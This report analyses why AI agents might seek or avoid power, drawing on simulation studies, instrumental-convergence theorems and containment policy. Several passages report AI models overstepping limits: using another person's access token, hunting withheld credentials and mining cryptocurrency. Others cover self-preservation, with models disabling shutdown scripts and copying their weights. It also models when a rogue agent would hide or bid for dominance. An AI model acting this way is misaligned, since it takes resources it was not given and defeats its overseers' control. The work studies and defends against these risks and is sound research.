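Agents in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) attacked at least as readily when they needed less food to survive. If need drove the attacks, they should have become more common as survival got harder. The study varied how much food 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to use up each turn. There were 76 attacks in one run and 85 in another at 2 units per turn, but only 19 at 7 units. Agents also died much sooner at 7 units, so they had less time to attack. As a share of all actions, attacks fell only from about 12 percent to 9 percent.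 Trade was most common at 5 units, with 29 exchanges. Most settings had a single run.

In *The Energy Society* (2026), thinking uses up the resource that agents need to survive. Each agent has a budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, and stops operating when the budget runs out. Agents also advise one another, and in the competitive version some of the advice was self-serving. An agent in this position that plans its defense at length uses up the tokens it is trying to protect.

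Other experiments are more relevant to the external loop. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
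| Two agents that know the game lasts ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents that can send messages | 42.5% |

Messages cut attacks by about a third, even though nothing bound the agents to keep their promises. Agents and their operators could also talk. But the rules favored attacking. A successful attack on a peaceful opponent ranked above lasting peace, and an attack ended the game, so nobody could retaliate later. An agent might therefore attack out of fear or greed. In the basic version, nearly all attacks came in the first period, before any spiral could develop.

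*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated nuclear crises in which spirals did develop. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, they chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

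The rules again explain part of this. Territory went to whichever side escalated more, so conceding usually meant losing territory. In one scenario, the models were told that they would lose their allies if they backed down, and in another, that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". We can't conclude from such games that AI agents are unable to back down.

The rules don't fully explain the results, because models behaved differently in the same scenario. In the scenario about allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond hints that they might use nuclear weapons. Claude and Gemini quickly escalated to threats against major cities, and their game ended in 16 turns. Different models have different reaction terms, in Richardson's sense, and a model's reaction term can also change with the situation. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war,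 GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. The deadline scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

The two powers in these games could lose forces but not build new ones. The results therefore show how threats can escalate, but not whether fear would lead an agent to accumulate resources.

An older study, *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), simulated nine GPT-3.5 agents that could farm, trade or rob each other. An agent facing a robber could resist, or it could escape the conflict by accepting the robber as its superior in return for protection. In the basic setup, all the agents eventually submitted to a single ruler. Over 85 runs with various settings, robbery fell from 39.1 percent of actions before that point to 3.7 percent afterward, while farming rose from 47.7 to 73.7 percent.

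Much of this outcome was built into the setup. The instructions described the agents as self-centered, free of ethical restraints and more concerned with glory than survival. Food wasn't scarce at first, since the agents' land produced an average of five units a day and they ate one. Submission was permanent, and when a superior submitted to another agent, its subordinates went with it. The number of independent agents could therefore fall but never rise, which made a single ruler likely eventually. The instructions also told agents to give in only after losing repeatedly. When Dai and colleagues limited the agents' memory to a single day, the agents forgot their defeats and took much longer to submit.

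## What this changes in arguments that AI agents will seek power

Defending a new server can take more resources than the server adds, and a sensible agent would then turn it down. The best-known arguments that AI agents will seek power mostly leave out the burden of keeping resources. In these arguments, an agent that gains a server can use it or leave it idle, so it is never worse off for having it.

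### A model in which resources can't hurt

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a universe divided into regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and more resources make more actions possible. The agent cares only about how the regions end up, and it may not care about some of them.

The main idea is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that produces new resources and causes no permanent loss of resources. For example, making solar panels takes energy, but the panels later replace it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and the resources from a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, then every best plan takes something from that region. The result also holds if the agent cares a little,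 as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose in the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a toy example in which each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn any bit to gain a unit of energy, which ruins the bit permanently, and it can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If the regions it cares about still have enough 0s to flip, the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in every other region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent that didn't care about people would strip the places where they live of resources, unless doing so took more resources than it yielded.

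The proof relies on the assumption that resources are "never detrimental" because they can only add to what the agent can do. In the model, unused resources carry over to the next step, and nobody steals them or reacts to their existence. If guarding a unit of energy used more than a unit of energy, the agent would leave the region alone.

A high defensive burden discourages holding resources more than it discourages using them up. The agent in the toy example can burn a bit and spend the energy right away, which leaves a thief very little to steal. Likewise, an agent that rents a thousand servers for one afternoon has almost nothing to defend the next morning. It is therefore safer to conclude that agents will consume resources than that they will accumulate them.

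### Theorems about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In their model, an agent moves among a finite set of states, and each state gives it some reward. The power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*. The discount rate *γ* is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and E is the average over the goals the agent might have.

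Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, and with four states to choose from it is 4/5.

The theorems hold for any set of rewards, even if they aren't drawn at random. If one choice leads to all the options that another does, or to a copy of them, at least as many ways of reassigning the rewards to states favor the first choice as favor the second. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so under most reassignments an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward does best to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favor staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

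These results apply to agents that choose perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, extends them to many other ways of choosing, including any that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

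The theorems cover one agent in an environment with fixed rules and no adversary that reacts strategically to what the agent holds. One could write thieves into those rules, but then a richer state might not offer more power. Suppose, for illustration, that a small holding gives an agent two safe options, for a power of 2/3. A large holding gives it four, for a power of 4/5, but also attracts an attack that shuts the agent down if it succeeds. The large holding offers more power only if the attack's chance of success is below 44 percent. The theorems would still be true in this case, but they would no longer imply that an agent should want more resources.

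### When one agent's options cost another

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) extended the definition of power to two agents, one representing a person and the other a powerful AI system. The two agents have unrelated goals. The simulated person first learns to move around a maze alone. The AI then learns its own best behavior while the person's behavior stays fixed.

Harris and Suo calculated both agents' power for every pair of positions in a 31-cell maze. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

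| Planning horizon | Both can occupy the same cell | They can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short (*γ* = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (*γ* = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation is negative in all four cases, even though neither agent wants to harm the other. When they can't share a cell, short-sighted agents both benefit from keeping their distance, which reduces the conflict. A far-sighted AI gains the option of trapping the person in a dead-end corridor, which makes the conflict worse. Signs of this option appeared fairly abruptly at a value of *γ* somewhere above 0.9.

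These results help explain why people might resist an agent whose goals are unrelated to theirs. But the simulated person can't resist, because Harris and Suo assume that AI learns much faster than people do, so the AI gains power without any defensive burden. A person who could adapt might stay out of the corridor or block the AI first.

### Carlsmith's premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), turned the informal argument into six premises about the period up to 2070:

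1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own situation.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Building aligned systems will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity.
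6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The defensive burden matters for the fourth and fifth premises because it affects whether seeking power is worthwhile and whether an agent can keep what it gains. Carlsmith supports the fourth premise by arguing that power is useful for almost any objective, so a misaligned agent has a reason to seek it "other things equal".

He considers the objection that most people aren't especially power-hungry. He replies that few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. People seek power when they can "get, use, and maintain" it easily. The defensive burden is part of maintaining power, but the example makes it easy to overlook because a bank and the courts would protect the person's money. An unauthorized agent that picked up the check would have to protect the money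 by itself.

In a later essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith writes that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. An agent has to compare its best way of seeking power with its best alternative. The comparison depends on the chance of success, how bad failure would be, what the agent would have to do along the way, and how satisfied it would be with the alternative. A defensive burden makes success less valuable, and free protection from an operator makes the alternative more attractive.

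Carlsmith thinks earlier writers could skip these details because they imagined an AI system able to take over the world easily and by many routes. Such a system wouldn't need to worry about failure, so even a slight advantage from having power would be enough reason to seek it. It would also have almost no defensive burden afterward. The classic argument is therefore strongest for an agent already close to dominance, and much weaker for one considering a small gain in resources, such as renting a second server.

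### Useful to have or worth pursuing

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that resources can be useful for many goals without agents being likely to pursue them. Agents may also pursue resources without permanently disempowering humanity, which the argument for catastrophe requires. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A defensive burden gives even an agent without scruples a reason to hesitate, since it would have to hide the money from the police.

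Gallow also argues that resources can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first. He adds that having more options than others can cause resentment and competition, which can raise what this report calls the defensive burden. When he analyzes agents with random desires, he finds a bias toward choices that allow more choices later, but no bias toward acquiring resources.

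Some people reply that acquiring resources would have only small downsides for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't assume the downsides are small without knowing what it wants. That answer works less well for the defensive burden. If a thief takes a server, the agent can't use it for any goal, so an observer can estimate what it takes to protect the server without knowing what the agent wants it for. If the estimate is low, the argument that agents will seek resources becomes stronger.

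Thorstad's main objection to the theorems is a thought experiment about Dreamland, a huge network of states that an agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there, so people could make agents harmless by telling them about it. A sophisticated agent would more likely notice that Dreamland's states are all much the same. In that case, we can't predict much about what an agent will do from the number of options available, whether those options are in Dreamland or on a thousand idle servers.

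He also doubts that we can treat a trained agent's values as if they could easily have been different. Someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her didn't end up with that preference by luck. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and argues that the existing philosophical accounts don't support the frightening conclusions about AI. On one common account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely than some alternative would, so the answer depends on which alternative is used. Holding 150 units of a resource may serve an agent's goal better than holding none but worse than holding 100, if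 defending the last 50 takes more than 50 units.

Agents may still seek resources even if all these objections are correct. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that AI systems may want power, but not enough to destroy humanity for it, much as a state can seek power without wiping out its competitors. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may have little predictive value. He expects it to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

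### Stay small or try for everything

A simple example shows why agents near dominance might behave differently. Suppose an agent with *R* units of resources has a defensive burden of 0.005*R*² up to 400 units. Above 400, no rival can attack it, and the burden falls to 20. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Holdings | Defensive burden | Left to use |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
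| 150 | 112.5 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 300 | 450 | nothing |
| 400 | 800 | nothing |
| Just over 400 | 20 | about 380 |

The best small holding is 100 units, where the marginal burden reaches 1. Between 200 and 400 units, the agent can't meet its burden even if it spends all its resources on defense.

Suppose the agent loses everything if it tries for the large holding and fails. An attempt with a chance of success *p* is then worth 380*p* on average, and staying small is worth 50, so the agent should make the attempt only if *p* is greater than 50/380, or about 13 percent.

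In the example, an agent with a poor chance of reaching dominance will stop at 100 units and may turn down more, even if they are offered for free. An agent with a better chance will make a single attempt to get past 400. If resources didn't need defending, either agent would accumulate them steadily, because every extra unit would help.

Gradual growth is dangerous for this agent because it has to pass through sizes it can't defend. Suppose it grows from 100 to 400 in three steps and loses everything if it fails at any step. To have a 13 percent chance of reaching 400, it needs about a 51 percent chance of surviving each step. With 30 steps, it needs about 93 percent at each. Small steps are better only if each is much less likely to provoke an attack, which might be the case if nobody notices them.

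Steady accumulation is still the right prediction when the marginal burden stays below 1 at every size. This is true of an authorized agent whose operator pays for its defense, and of an agent whose wallet needs the same equipment for any balance. The example fits an unauthorized agent better, because its growth alarms people who can stop it. The sudden drop in burden at 400 is the least realistic part of the example, because an agent that outgrows its rivals still faces thieves and governments. If the burden never drops, the agent has no reason to attempt dominance and should stay small.

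### Risk, time and survival

The 13 percent figure assumes that the agent values every unit equally, cares about the long run and gets nothing if it fails. Changing these assumptions greatly changes the result.

| Agent | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|
| Values every unit equally | 13% |
| Values the square root of what it has left | 36% |
| Can't use more than 50 units | no chance is high enough |
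| Can't do its task with fewer than 300 units | any chance is enough |
| Has only an even chance of keeping its small holding | 7% |
| Looks ten years ahead, and the attempt takes two | 16% |
| Looks three years ahead, and the attempt takes two | 39% |

The square root represents a risk-averse agent, since each extra unit is worth less to it than the one before. An agent with a modest task gains nothing from dominance, while one with an enormous task loses nothing by seeking it, because its small holding is useless for that task. The fifth row shows that threatening small agents is dangerous, because an agent that expects to lose what it has anyway will accept worse odds in a bid for dominance.

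In the last two rows, the agent receives its usable resources every year but gets nothing during the attempt. An agent that looks ahead two years or less would never try. In Carlsmith's more ordinary example, an agent has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Hacking into extra compute might help in principle, but the agent may not have time. He thinks many useful tasks are too short to make large-scale resource acquisition worthwhile, though he mentions managing a retirement portfolio as an exception.

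Indifference to survival can make an agent safer or more reckless. An agent that accepts shutdown has no reason to seek dominance to protect itself from its operator. But an agent might be indifferent to its survival and still care intensely about its task. Suppose that if it tried to gain dominance and failed, its operator would start a replacement that did the task just as well with the original 100 units. Failure would then not set back the agent's goal, so any chance of success would justify an attempt. An agent that is willing to be shut down is therefore safe only if it also respects the limits on what it may take.

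### Why current models take extra resources

Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 describe several cases of models taking resources that nobody had given them. Most of the models seem to have been trying to finish a task.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), its report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a task that required signing in to GitHub. The model had no login. It found an access token that it knew belonged to someone else and used it without asking. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports that early versions searched the memory of running programs for credentials that Anthropic had withheld. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal.

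The GitHub case also weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving good moral reasons. He takes such answers as evidence that language models are less likely to pursue a badly specified goal regardless of the harm. But a model can correctly identify a token as someone else's and still use it.

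Some apparent attempts to survive also look like attempts to finish a task. In tests by the nonprofit Palisade Research, models working through math problems sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut them down. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined this behavior in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models they tested complied when told clearly that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems.

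Other cases are harder to explain this way. *Let It Flow* (2025), from a team at Alibaba, reports that an agent called ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to do either. The team described both as side effects of training the agent to use tools. Mining turns compute into money, which looks more like accumulation than borrowing a token does, but the team didn't establish that the agent had any plans for the money.

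Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a few fictional test scenarios in which the model copied its own weights, the numbers that define it, to an outside server. It generally did this only when it was about to be retrained in clearly harmful ways and had an easy opportunity to escape. This suggests a motive to preserve its values, which is closer to seeking lasting power than using someone's token for a single task is.

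The reports are stronger evidence of models taking resources than of their reasons for doing so. Developers have to infer a model's motives from its actions and written reasoning, and they have an interest in concluding that those motives are harmless. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

The instrumental convergence thesis predicts that agents will take resources to finish a task. But most of these cases show no sign that the models wanted to keep the resources afterward. An agent that uses a token once and forgets it has almost nothing to defend, so these cases can't show whether agents would stay small or attempt dominance when defense takes a lot of effort. Longer tasks could provide better evidence. An agent that runs a business for a year may want to keep a useful login for the next month's work, which would give it a reason to defend the login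 even if it cares only about the task.

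## What this implies for containing AI agents

An operator can keep its agent from holding on to a useful login by making the login expire every night. This works no matter how hard the login is to defend. Other containment measures work by making resources harder to defend, so their effect depends on how hard those resources already were to defend.

Suppose a new check forces an unauthorized agent to spend an extra 0.3 units on hiding each unit of resources it takes. If each unit previously took 0.8 to defend, it now takes 1.1, and a sensible agent stops taking more. If it previously took 0.1, it now takes 0.4, and the agent still gains 0.6 from every unit. (All the numbers in these examples are illustrative.)

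### Making unauthorized growth harder to protect

An unauthorized agent that rents servers has to pay for them, and it usually needs an account in somebody's name. If payments are traceable and providers check identities, both the payment and the account become evidence.

US banks already have to identify the owners of a business when it opens an account. *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau wants to change how often banks collect this information. The frequency matters because an agent that takes over an old account benefits from a check the real owner passed years ago.

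Rules for compute are patchier. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes a 2024 US proposal to require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, and lists it as not enacted. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Microsoft's president was still calling for mandatory screening of AI developers.

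A narrower rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires data centers to investigate who owns or controls their customers. The rule targets companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo, not AI agents, but governments could use the same method to look for large unauthorized operations.

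The main objection to such checks is that they push agents toward small hidden operations, and the threshold in that rule shows how. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule covers a data center only if it provides such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which would rent for about $13 million a year at $2 an hour each. If a copy of a very large model needs 128 processors, an agent could run five copies without reaching the threshold. The rule combines data centers only if they work as one system, so a similar rule for AI agents would miss an operation split into separate, unconnected cells. Such a rule could still obstruct an agent that needs thousands of processors in one place to train a new model.

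Identity checks can favor large operations. Suppose a false identity costs an agent $2,000 and has a 1 percent chance of being exposed each year.

| Compute rented per year | Cost if one identity can rent any amount | Cost if each identity can rent $10,000 | Chance that someone exposes at least one identity under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $2,000 (20%) | $2,000 (20%) | 1% |
| $100,000 | $2,000 (2%) | $20,000 (20%) | 10% |
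| $1 million | $2,000 (0.2%) | $200,000 (20%) | 63% |

Without a limit, the check seriously hinders the smallest agent but barely affects the largest. A limit keeps the burden share at 20 percent and makes the risk of discovery rise with size. A provider could let customers exceed the limit after a closer review.

Some AI companies also check identities themselves. Claude Help Center's *Identity verification on Claude* states that Anthropic asks some users for a physical government ID and may ask for a live selfie. An agent would need a human accomplice or a convincing fake to pass these checks. But SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that the June 2026 policy change affects only a small group of flagged accounts.

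Geudens (2026), in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, argues that mandatory identification also creates stores of personal data that thieves can use. He cites the theft of data on about 1.2 million people in Flanders through a single server. Stolen data could help an agent pass weak checks elsewhere, but a check that requires the physical document and a live face is harder to pass with data alone.

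Stricter checks on small operations can also make a single large attempt at dominance more attractive. In the earlier threshold example, a small holding was worth 50 to the agent and dominance was worth 380, so the agent needed a 13 percent chance of success to try for dominance. If checks reduce the value of the small holding to 25, a 7 percent chance is enough. An agent with a 10 percent chance would have stayed small before the checks but would now make the attempt. Combining the checks with audits for large, unexplained uses of compute could prevent this by reducing the agent's chance of success to 5 percent.

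### Keeping one gain from leading to the next

Expiring permissions reduce cumulativity, because an agent has less time to use one login to get another. Suppose an agent finds an average of one new login for every 20 days it holds an old one. If logins last 30 days, each leads to an average of 1.5 more, and the number keeps growing. If they last 10 days, each leads to an average of 0.5 more, so one stolen login leads to an average of two in total, counting the first.

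Credential expiry works even if nobody detects the agent or outspends it. It is therefore most useful when acquired resources lower the agent's defensive burden, because people most need to stop an agent early if each login it gains makes it harder to remove.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) proposes a version of this for public services and businesses that deal with customers' AI agents. Each agent carries a permission that states what it may do, how much it may spend and until when. Before any important action, the service checks the digital signature of the agent's operator and confirms that the permission covers that exact action and is still valid. Loosemore acknowledges a gap in the proposal, which is that some agents work inside the customer's own browser, where a service may not be able to tell them from the customer.

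The best objection to expiring permissions is that somebody has to renew them. Whoever controls the renewal system controls every permission it issues, so that system becomes the most valuable target. If employees have to approve hundreds of renewals a day, they may stop reading the requests. An approaching deadline could also give an agent a reason to hurry or to take what it can, as may have happened with GPT-5.2 in Payne's simulated crises. An operator can reduce this pressure by making renewal routine for agents that have stayed within their limits.

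Credits that an agent can't transfer reduce cumulativity in a different way, because the agent can't exchange spare compute for money or logins. They also make the agent less attractive to thieves. The $5,000 attack in the earlier example paid off if the agent held more than $25,000 in cash. If a thief can extract only a tenth of the credits' value, the agent would have to hold more than $250,000 in credits for the same attack to pay off.

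However, an agent may be able to use credits it can't sell to produce something it can sell. Alibaba's ROME agent, for example, used processors to mine cryptocurrency. To prevent this, a cloud company would have to restrict what the credits can pay for as well as who can spend them, which would make them less useful for legitimate work.

Separate accounts for separate tasks keep one stolen password from exposing everything, but they also enlarge an authorized agent's attack surface. Separation works best when one security program can monitor all the accounts and no account can reset another's password.

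### Giving an authorized agent less to defend

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. For example, a purchasing agent that only compares prices can have a login that reads the supplier database but can't place orders, so a thief who steals the login can't use it to place orders.

Spending caps limit how much a thief can steal from an agent. If an agent can send at most $1,000 a day and its operator would notice a theft within three days, a thief can take no more than $3,000, whether the balance is $10,000 or $1 million. The burden of defending against thieves then stops rising with the balance. Caps also limit the damage if the agent misbehaves, so they help whether resources raise or lower the defensive burden.

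If many agents share a flaw, an operator needs a cap on their combined spending as well as on each agent's, because a thief who can take $3,000 from each of 1,000 agents gets $3 million. The agent's own control panel is a poor place to set these caps, because an intruder like the one who robbed AIXBT could change them. Loosemore proposes that the service receiving the request set its own caps and ask the customer to confirm anything unusual or irreversible. Confirmation offers some protection even when the service can't tell that an agent is acting.

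Tight permissions can leave a lawful agent open to theft, because an agent that notices an intruder may be unable to change its password or move its money to safety. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) makes a similar point about AI systems in general, that restricting access reduces misuse but can also limit the spread of defensive uses. One compromise is to let the agent freeze its accounts but not reopen them. A thief who gained this power could cause a nuisance but couldn't take any money.

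An operator that isn't liable for other people's losses may ignore them when deciding how much to spend on protection. In the earlier example of an agent with $100,000, the best security spending was $1,236, which left a 2.2 percent risk of loss. Suppose a breach would also cost the operator's suppliers $900,000. If the operator had to compensate them, its best spending would rise to $6,071 and the risk would fall to 0.7 percent.

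AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, makes it harder for operators to avoid paying for harm their agents cause. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defenses, so the law doesn't make operators pay for everything their agents do.

Liability has little effect on an operator that couldn't pay the damages. Compulsory insurance could help, since an insurer can demand spending caps before it offers coverage. But insurers may not want to offer it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Liability could also tempt an operator to hide its agent's escape, when early warning would be most valuable. A law could counter this by reducing the damages for operators that report an escape promptly.

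Protection for authorized agents also gives them a reason to stay authorized, since they would lose it by leaving.

### Giving an agent less reason to protect itself

Training agents to accept shutdown could remove the burden of defending themselves against their operators, and with it one motive for acquiring resources. Successful training would do this whether resources raise or lower the defensive burden. It matters most if they lower it, because other people may then be unable to stop an agent that has acquired many resources. The main objection is again that a model could fake acceptance during tests.

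Promises could also weaken the motive, because a model that expects its weights to survive has less reason to resist retirement. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. One of its reasons was that some models had acted in tests to avoid being replaced.

How much a promise helps depends on its conditions. Suppose the promise is worth 20 units to the agent in the threshold example. If it applies only to agents that have respected their limits, the value of staying small rises from 50 to 70, and the chance of success the agent needs to try for dominance rises from 13 to 18 percent. If it applies to every agent, including one that tries and fails, the required chance rises only to about 14 percent. Anthropic's promise is closer to the second kind, since it covers all the models the company has publicly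 released. It could still reassure a model that mainly fears deletion and has no interest in dominance.

A promise also has to be believable. Anthropic could change its policy or go bankrupt, and developers often test models in invented situations, so a model has reason to doubt what it reads about its future. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would be more credible because courts could enforce them. But a promise that emphasizes survival might teach later models to worry about survival, which could provoke the behavior it was meant to prevent.

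Promises become less effective as an agent's prospects improve. If the agent has a 50% chance of reaching dominance, the attempt is worth 190 to it, and people would have to add 140 to the value of its small holding to make staying small equally attractive. People therefore can't rely on promises alone if resources greatly reduce an agent's defensive burden.

### How authorities might respond to an uncontrolled agent

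*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, a US research organization, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread around the world.

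The players wanted to deter China from further military action if it was responsible, but wanted its rapid help to lock down networks if a rogue agent was. They couldn't do both, so an agent that nobody can identify gains protection without using its resources on defense. Players wanted a reliable way to trace an agent's origin or owner. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

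These were two-hour discussions of a deliberately extreme scenario. They are better evidence of what officials would want to know than of which responses would work.

Authorities may have few good options once an agent has spread worldwide. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three drastic ones:

- Nuclear explosions high above the Earth could damage electronics, but covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 of them. Many buildings would shield the equipment inside, and other countries could mistake the explosions for a nuclear attack.
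- An internet shutdown would disrupt essential services and probably leave parts of the network running.
- Specialized AI systems could hunt the rogue agent, but they might fail or get out of control themselves.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that prevention therefore matters most. His analysis leaves out local measures such as cutting power to individual data centers, which would be more useful against an agent that hasn't spread far.

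Vermeer's analysis also gives a reason an agent's defensive burden against authorities might fall once the agent is very large. Even authorities with enormous resources can't use them freely if every remaining option would badly harm the public. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. They recommend that governments track compute and that developers decide in advance when to escalate.

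Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes matching the response to the severity of the incident. Authorities would start by monitoring more closely and isolating particular systems. They could then shut down networks and deny the agent compute, and would turn off power grids only in the worst case. For accidents, such as many agents reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, he prefers automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. Authorities might not know at first whether they face an accident or a hostile agent, and his framework doesn't cover how they would find out.

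He also recommends preparing society to withstand the shutdowns. Suppose an agent is likely to cause $20 billion in damage, but cutting off the data centers it uses would cost $50 billion because hospitals and food suppliers depend on them. Authorities would hesitate to do it. If backup systems reduced that cost to $5 billion, they could act, and the agent's defensive burden would rise even though its resources hadn't changed. Such preparation is especially useful against an agent that becomes safer from shutdown by spreading into systems people need.

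Gruetzemacher expects preparation to also deter hostile agents by making them less sure that a takeover could succeed. Such deterrence requires an agent to estimate its chances accurately, and the models METR tested were poor at predicting which plans would work.

Preparation could also make people quicker to shut down harmless agents. In the earlier bargaining example, each side lost 10 in a fight, and people preferred to act early only if growth would raise the agent's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. If backups reduced people's loss to 2, they would prefer to act early for any rise of more than 12 points. An agent that accepts shutdown would have no reason to resist this, but one that doesn't would have a stronger reason to hide before it grows.
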